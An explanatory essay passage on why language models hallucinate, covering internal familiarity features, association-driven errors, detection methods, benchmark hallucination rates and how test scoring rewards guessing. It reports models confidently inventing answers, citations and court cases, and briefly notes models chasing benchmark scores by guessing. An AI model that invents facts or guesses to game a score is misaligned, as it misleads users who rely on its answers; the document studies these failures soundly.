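These features also affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues artificially strengthened the unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. The same intervention could also make it decline a question about a famous player. The feature reduced the attention that later layers gave to the name, which disrupted the step that extracts facts from it. The effects were similar but weaker in the two larger models. The researchers found the features in the base model, but the same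 features controlled refusals in the chat model, so post-training seems to have used an existing signal.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. "Can't answer" features are active by default whenever a user asks a question, and features for known entities suppress them. The model declined to say which sport Michael Batkin plays because it did not recognise the name. When the researchers activated the known-entity features, the model named a seemingly random sport.

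The same mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the fact it is asked for. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. The known-entity features were weakly active, and strongly suppressing them eventually made the model decline. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it declined without any intervention. These case studies cover only a few prompts, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the mechanism is probably only part of the explanation.

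The internal signal is useful for detecting wrong answers but far from reliable. Ferrando and colleagues looked for a separate feature that distinguished right from wrong answers when an earlier Gemma chat model had chosen to answer. The best one had an AUROC of 0.73, and in ordinary text it was active in passages about undisclosed or unknown information. They acknowledge that their labels may also include some guesses. A model that guessed two facts from a name would count as knowing the entity.

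### Wrong associations with familiar subjects

A detector that relies on unfamiliarity will miss errors about familiar subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. He was born in Honolulu, but his name often appears with Chicago, and the same association helps the model correctly answer where he studied or worked.

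Researchers tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 12,293 questions about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention from the person's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they classed the error as driven by an association with the person. In Llama, 16% of errors overall were of this kind. The share was about 29% for the most popular people, because errors with no such association were much less common for them.

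The table gives the AUROC of several detectors for Llama. The results for Mistral were similar.

| Detector | Errors driven by an association | Other errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Consistency across five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe at the end of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |

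Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly show whether a model is drawing on what it has stored about a subject, and indicate little about whether the answer is true. In one analysis, a detector that caught 60% of the association-driven errors also flagged 32% of correct answers. For the other errors, the same setting caught 87% and flagged only 7.5% of correct answers.

Part of this contrast comes from how the study sorted the errors. By definition, every association-driven error depends on the name more than the average right answer does, so a detector that measures this dependence was bound to do badly on them. But the sorting doesn't explain everything, because it used only attention, and the answer's probability and the activity at the name also looked much like those of right answers. The result still shows that a substantial group of errors resembles recall in several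 ways at once.

Familiarity may also have let Saynova and colleagues distinguish recall from guesses about invented people. It did not separate right answers from wrong ones in the study by Cheang and colleagues, because that study used real people, many of them famous.

Refusal training also worked less well on association-driven errors. After training on 1,000 errors without a strong association, Llama declined 82% of new questions that produced such errors, but only 28% of those that produced association-driven errors. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Training on association-driven errors instead raised the refusal rate for questions with those errors to only 33%. The experiments used small models and short questions, and did not test whether a model's stated confidence would work better.

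### Checking the neighbouring facts

Another approach is to ask about related facts. A model that has learned a lot about a person should be able to answer several questions about them, while one that relies on a single association may fail most of the others. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, turned this idea into a score called neighbour-consistency belief:

NCB = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_m)^(1/m)

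Here p is the share of samples that answer the main question correctly, and p₁ to p_m are the shares for m related questions. If a model always gets the main question right and gets three related questions right 90%, 80% and 50% of the time, its score is about 0.71. The score is zero if the model gets any related question wrong every time.

Xu and colleagues started with 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 samples, so its self-consistency was perfect. After they added misleading context, accuracy fell to 33.8%. In one case, the model correctly named Marcelo Viana as a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, then switched to Jacob Palis when the prompt said that six other AI agents had given that answer.

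They then built a set of 2,000 facts, each with about eight related facts, and compared roughly the highest-scoring third with the lowest-scoring facts. All of these questions had perfect self-consistency at the start. The table shows how far accuracy fell under milder pressure from other agents' statements.

| Model | Highest-scoring 35% | Lowest-scoring 35% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 16.0% | 25.7% |
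| Qwen3 30B | 17.6% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3 30B with thinking | 11.3% | 22.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7% | 28.3% |

The related facts therefore carry information that self-consistency does not capture. The gap persisted across Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Asking a model to reconsider its answer in a second turn usually reduced the damage, but asking for step-by-step reasoning sometimes increased it.

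The researchers also used the idea in training. They taught Qwen2.5 32B a set of 100 facts it had got wrong, and trained it to give the same answer whatever related or irrelevant text came before the question. Accuracy under pressure averaged 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the better of two ordinary fine-tuning methods.

Every answer in the main comparison was correct to begin with, so these results show how easily misleading text can change a correct answer, not whether the score can detect hallucinations. Computing the score also requires the correct answers to the related questions, which a user checking an obscure fact may not have. Asking related questions could still help with guesses like the one about Ivan Volkov. A model relying only on the surname might name his country confidently but would probably fail on his employer and university, unless the surname predicted those too.

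### Removing the misleading clue

More recent work looks for errors that models make even when they have the facts they need. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) used ScientistQA, a set of questions in which models use several clues to choose between two people. It also tested models separately on the two facts that settle each choice. A Claude model in a setting labelled "low" got both facts right for 76% of the questions, but still chose the wrong person in 19% of those cases. These mistakes made up 61% of its errors.

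Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, designed a detector for such errors. One of their questions asks for a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the All-Stars, and offers Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The second clue rules out Clapton, yet the model chose Clapton, possibly because it associated the record label more strongly with him. The detector works in two stages:

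1. Find the keyword that most affects the model's preference between the two answers.
2. Remove it, ask again and see how the preference changes.

Removing a keyword should shift the model's support to the other candidate if a misleading association produced the answer, but should leave the model undecided if the keyword was good evidence for a right answer. The size of the change isn't enough to distinguish these cases, because single keywords affected right answers about as much as wrong ones. A detector that used the whole pattern of changes reached an AUROC of 0.910 on ScientistQA questions for which the model could state the underlying facts.

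Tong and colleagues also tested whether training frequency causes these preferences. They invented 50 pairs of people who shared several facts, then trained three models further on text that mentioned one of these facts more often for one person than for the other. The larger this imbalance, the more the fact pushed the model towards the person it had appeared with more often. The effect was strong in a Ministral 3 model and weak in a Llama 3.2 model. This is better causal evidence than the Wikipedia counts, but it concerns the models' preferences, not the failure of detectors.

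Different kinds of error probably need different detectors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that a rewording corrects from errors that recur in every wording, and asks whether the same methods can catch both. Tong and colleagues distinguish four causes of error: missing knowledge, wrong knowledge, distracting clues and unstable reasoning. They recommend removing keywords when the cause is distracting clues, measuring uncertainty when it is unstable reasoning, and checking outside evidence when the model's knowledge is missing or wrong.

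Removing keywords from a question is unlikely to expose an answer guessed from a surname. Without "Volkov", a question about Ivan Volkov's birthplace contains almost no information about him, so the model would become undecided, and this method treats indecision as a sign that the original answer was right. If the training data never stated where he was born, only evidence from outside the model can show that the guess is wrong.

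## How far can users trust the factual answers of current models?

The best language model of late 2026 answers about four in five hard factual questions correctly from memory. How a model handles questions it can't answer matters nearly as much to users, because some models decline almost all of them and others guess at more than half. Benchmarks report this behaviour as a hallucination rate, but the formula varies between benchmarks.

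### What the rate is a share of

Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines to answer 40. Its wrong answers are 10% of all questions, 20% of the questions it didn't get right, and 17% of the answers it gave. The table adds two more invented models.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right / wrong / declined | 50 / 10 / 40 | 80 / 12 / 8 | 20 / 8 / 72 |
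| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 10% | 12% | 8% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 17% | 13% | 29% |

The share of a model's answers that are wrong, which is 29% for Model C and 13% for Model B, is the more useful error rate for a reader. Model C looks best and Model B worst if wrong answers are instead counted as a share of the questions a model got wrong or didn't answer, but that rate measures how a model behaves when it doesn't know.

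News reports tend to confuse a model's hallucination rate with the share of all questions it answers wrongly. In *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) writes that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon hallucinates 4.2% of the time on factual questions. The figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which divides wrong answers by all responses that are not correct, including partial answers and refusals. So Carbon gave wrong answers to about 4% of the questions it failed to get right, and to a smaller share of all questions.

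Error rates depend on the task as well. Voss also cites a summarisation leaderboard on which Gemini 2.5 Flash has a hallucination rate of 3.3%, where a hallucination is a claim that the summarised document doesn't support. When Zhao and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash SimpleQA questions with thinking on, it gave false answers to 48% of them.

### Standings in late 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 questions, and models answer each one once, without tools. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer neither raises nor lowers it.

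Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 takes the top three places, at three levels of reasoning effort. At the highest level it gets 79% of the questions right and has a net score of 67, so it must get about 12% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B is next, at 8%. A model with 1.7 billion parameters can hold few of these facts, so it probably ranks this high because it declines most of the questions.

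Carbon's accuracy is between 45% and about 66%. Voss reports that it passed 45%, and if it had passed about 66% with so few errors, it would have had one of the top three net scores. The table compares Carbon with some other models. The last two columns are calculated from the others and leave out partial answers.

| Model | Version | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
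| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22% | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 24% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | About 57% | 12% | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 45% to 66% | 4% | 1% to 2% | 2% to 5% |

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model when it came out, but that its hallucination rate was far above the 36% of Claude Opus 4.7. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 later took the lead on accuracy, but had a hallucination rate 9 percentage points higher than Fable 5's. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions, and it got 1.8 points more of them right than Fable 5 and about 1.8 points more wrong, so the two models had the same net score.

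OpenAI's next generation made a larger change. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. Both figures come from version 1 of the test. Version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores, so an easier test does not explain the rise from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2.

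A high hallucination rate can also result from answering more questions correctly. If Fable 5.2 gets 79 questions right and 12 wrong and declines 9, its rate is 12 out of the 21 it didn't answer correctly, or 57%. If it answers one of the declined questions correctly, the rate rises to 12 out of 20, or 60%, with no new errors. Artificial Analysis's overall index of model intelligence gives accuracy a weight of 10% and gives 100% minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. With those weights, the extra correct answer would lower the combined contribution of the two measures from 10.04 points to 10.00. The rate is useful for comparing models of similar accuracy, but much less useful for comparing a very large model with a small one.

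The Claude results carry the label "fallback" because Anthropic can pass a question that its safety filters flag to another model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 took over in about 8% of tasks across the whole index, mostly scientific questions. Some of the test questions are public, so a developer could have trained on them, but there is little sign of this. A model trained on the public questions should do better on those than on the private ones, but across 86 models, net scores on the two sets differed by only 0.2 points on average.

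Among open models, accuracy on this benchmark rises strongly with size, as it does for obscure facts and scholarly references.

The following scores on SimpleQA Verified and on FACTS, Google's set of factuality tests, date from December 2025, before the GPT-6, Claude 5 and Gemini 4 families, so they are a poor guide to current models. Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified for Gemini 3 Pro, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro also led on FACTS, with 68.8%. Google built the test that its own model led, though Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* notes that Google keeps some questions private and accepts models from other companies.

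### Why guessing pays

Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this scoring keeps models hallucinating, because a model that guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits uncertainty. For example, a guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point.

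Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace false answers to two stages of a model's development. In pretraining, a model learns to produce plausible text. To produce only true statements, it would have to distinguish them from false ones that look just as plausible, and for a fact like someone's birthday, the rest of the text gives no clue to which is true. Some errors are therefore a statistical consequence of learning to predict text. Later, developers tune and select models by their accuracy on benchmarks, which rewards answering even when the answer is a guess.

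Subtracting points for errors changes the calculation. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs k points and declining scores zero, a model with confidence c can expect to score

c − k(1 − c)

by answering. This is above zero only if c > k / (1 + k). The table applies the rule to a birthday that the model doesn't know and to a birthplace that it guesses from a surname with 90% confidence, as in the earlier example.

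| Cost of a wrong answer | Break-even confidence | Unknown birthday (0.3%) | Birthplace from a surname (90%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | Guess | Guess |
| 1 | 50% | Decline | Guess |
| 3 | 75% | Decline | Guess |
| 9 | 90% | Decline | Either |
| 19 | 95% | Decline | Decline |

The net score of AA-Omniscience corresponds to a cost of 1. Google's scoring for SimpleQA Verified has no explicit penalty, but it does discourage wild guesses. It takes the harmonic mean of two shares, right answers among all questions and right answers among those attempted, which works out as

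F = 2 × right / (all questions + questions attempted)

Answering one more question raises F only if the chance of being right is above F/2. Model A in the first table has an F of 62.5%, so answering raises its F whenever that chance is above about 31%.

How heavily to penalize a wrong answer depends on the user. Fable 5.2 gets more questions right than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also gets more wrong. Carbon becomes the better choice once one wrong answer does as much harm as a certain number of right answers do good. Based on the figures above, that number is between 1.2 and 3.5, and the range is wide because Carbon's accuracy is uncertain. Fable is clearly better for a pub quiz, and Carbon is probably better for looking up a drug dose.

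A test that rewards declining to answer is also a worse test of what a model has stored. For this reason, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the *SimpleQA Verified* benchmark independently, took the opposite approach to Kalai and colleagues. When Epoch asked the questions alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%, so their accuracy reflected willingness to answer as well as knowledge. Since August 2026, Epoch has told models that "This is a guessing game, not a test" and that errors carry no penalty. In the models it tested again, refusals fell from an average of 15% to under 1%. Epoch reports plain accuracy and has retired the scores from before the change.

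The two positions are compatible if they apply to different tests. A test of recall should require an answer to every question, while a test of whether users can rely on a model should penalize wrong answers. Problems arise when developers use a recall test as a target for the product.

It is harder to establish that scoring rules cause much of the hallucination in current models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, so the argument depends on developers responding to evaluations. They may respond slowly, since AA-Omniscience has penalised errors since November 2025, yet OpenAI's later GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still guessed on most of the questions they could not answer. GPT-6 Astra shows that a developer can sharply cut the rate of such guessing without losing accuracy, but it does not show that a change in incentives was the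 reason.

How well a penalty works also depends on how accurate the model's confidence is. The OpenAI article describes a chatbot that gave three different titles for Kalai's doctoral dissertation and three different birthdays, all wrong. A model can learn to decline when its answers vary this much. But as the table shows, even a well-calibrated model would keep guessing birthplaces from surnames until the penalty for each error exceeded nine points. Wild guesses should therefore stop at much lower penalties than plausible ones.

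### Search as a remedy

Many chatbots can search the web before they answer. Searching supplies facts that are missing from the weights or have changed since training, and it gives the user sources to check.

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, tested how far it helps with hard questions. They prepared 950 opening questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding, and required models to cite a source for their factual claims. A second language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions. An automated judge then searched the web and read the sources in full to check whether they supported each claim.

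Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without search and about 30% with it on the HalluHard benchmark, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. The rate with search was the lowest of any configuration in the study, compared with 38.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with search, but few lawyers or doctors could accept it. Both models date from late 2025, and the researchers chose difficult questions, so current models should do better on everyday questions. The rates are not comparable with those of AA-Omniscience because HalluHard tests whether a source supports a claim, so a model could fail by citing the wrong page for a true statement.

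HalluHard is better evidence of the benefit of search than FACTS, because it tested the same model on the same questions with and without search. The gap in FACTS is larger. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6 on questions it had to answer from memory and 73.2 on those it could search for, according to Hacks/Hackers. But the two scores come from different sets of questions, so the gap combines the effect of search with any difference in difficulty.

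Some errors remain with search because it only changes what is in the prompt. The model still has to choose a page, read it correctly and judge whether it is accurate. Luo and colleagues found that models often adopt a false answer from a document even when they would have answered correctly without it, so search can make an answer worse. If a model gives the capitals of large countries correctly 99% of the time without search, and the pages it finds are right 95% of the time, always following the page raises its error rate from 1% to 5%. For the founding dates of towns, which the model might get right only 30% of the time, equally accurate pages would cut the error rate from 70% to 5%.

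Fan and colleagues report that hallucinations become more common as a conversation goes on, because early errors lead to later ones. For example, if a model invents a court case in its first answer and the user asks a follow-up question about that case, the model may look for material to support it.

Citations help only if someone opens them. Voss describes a study by the marketing firm First Page Sage which found that a cited source was more likely to be wrong than the answer on the three lowest-ranked platforms.

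### Errors that reach people

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026 and scored the answers by hand. The questions were the kind the public asks, ranging from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods on the more sensitive subjects. The most common weaknesses involved facts that depend on time or place. Chatbots gave outdated figures as current or missed policy changes, and several presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. In these cases the model probably learned a true statement but dropped the condition that made it true, much as a better-known fact can displace a related one.

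A set of 22 questions is too small to estimate how often chatbots mislead the public. But asking each question every day can show whether the answers change over time, which a single test can't, and in a handful of cases they did change.

Google DeepMind's benchmark, Humanity's First Exam, uses easy questions and measures how often a model gets them right every time. The top score was 92.4%, achieved by another company's model (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). This standard is stricter than it sounds, because a model that is right 99.9% of the time, independently on each attempt, has only about a 90% chance of getting a question right a hundred times in a row.

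Courts provide the clearest record of harm. Voss reports that by June 2026, a public tracker had found 1,598 US cases involving AI-invented citations, up from about 200 a year earlier. One court ordered two lawyers to pay more than $110,000 over filings with 15 non-existent cases and eight invented quotations. A legal citation, like a scholarly reference, has a fixed format that a model can fill in with plausible names and numbers.

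Far more lawyers may have been using models, and judges and opponents had learned to check citations, so the eightfold rise doesn't mean that models became less reliable. The count can't be turned into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings contained AI-generated citations that were all correct. But it does show that trained professionals with a lot to lose and access to legal databases often failed to look up what a model told them.

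Other institutions have made the same mistake. In October 2025, Deloitte Australia partly refunded the government for a review that cost about 440,000 Australian dollars and contained invented references. Responsibility may also shift towards the companies that run the models. In May 2026, the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for harmful false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries it places above search results, because it considered them Google's own statements. Voss notes that it is unclear whether courts elsewhere will follow.

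### When the user is the one who is wrong

A model can answer a factual question correctly and still respond badly when a user believes something else. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarises a study in which Suzgun, Zou and colleagues put 13,000 questions to 24 models. Some questions asked whether a statement was true. Others began "I believe that…" and tested whether the model would acknowledge that the speaker held the belief.

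Someone who says they believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia does believe it, so a model should acknowledge the belief even though it is false. But GPT-4o and later models were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, and older models were 38.6% less likely. The models tended to correct the error instead.

A plausible explanation for this is that post-training teaches models to correct users, and that a false statement after "I believe" triggers the correction whatever the question was. Models would then be using the statement's truth as a surface cue, as they did when they judged whether a familiar conclusion followed from an unrelated premise. Ignorance of the facts doesn't explain this, since the newer models judged true and false statements correctly about 91% of the time. A general inability to reason about beliefs doesn't explain it either, since the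 newer models were only 1.6% less accurate on false statements than on true ones when the statement began "Mary believes that…".

In most conversations users need the correction, so whether this result is a problem is partly a matter of taste. It matters more when the belief itself is the subject. For example, if a psychiatrist's AI assistant replaces a patient's delusion with the facts, its record of what the patient believes is wrong. The models in this study are now old, and the size of the effect may have changed.

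### Which answers to check

A reader can't see how a model arrived at an answer, but can often tell from the question how likely a guess is.

Rare facts are more worth checking than common ones, even when they concern a famous subject. The risk of error seems highest for subjects that are obscure but real. On *HalluHard*, models invented details about niche subjects but tended to decline to answer when the subject was made up. A real but little-known name gives a model enough associations to build an answer from.

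Reverse questions, which ask for a fact in the opposite direction from the one the model probably learned, are riskier than direct ones, especially when the model answers without thinking. A user can check such an answer by turning the question round. For example, if a model names Oasis as the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk, the user can ask where Oasis first played. Matching answers are encouraging, though both could come from the same association.

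Answers that fit a common pattern need checking whenever there is reason to think the case might be an exception. Suppose 900 of 1,000 people with Russian surnames were born in Russia. A model knows the birthplaces of half the people born in Russia and half of those born elsewhere, and it answers "Russia" for everyone else. It is wrong about only 50 of the 1,000 people, but those 50 are half of the people born outside Russia.

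| | Model answers "Russia" | Model answers another country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 900 | 50 |
| Wrong | 50 | 0 |

The model is right 95% of the time, so anyone testing it on a random sample would reasonably trust it. But it gives the wrong birthplace for half of the 100 people who were born somewhere other than the pattern predicts. In this example, its unexpected answers are all correct because only recall could have produced them. Real models also make errors that go against the pattern, so an unexpected answer doesn't prove recall.

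Asking the model again about someone like Ivan Volkov would not help. The user needs a source that mentions him specifically, such as an interview or an official biography. A page about the surname's origin would only repeat the pattern.
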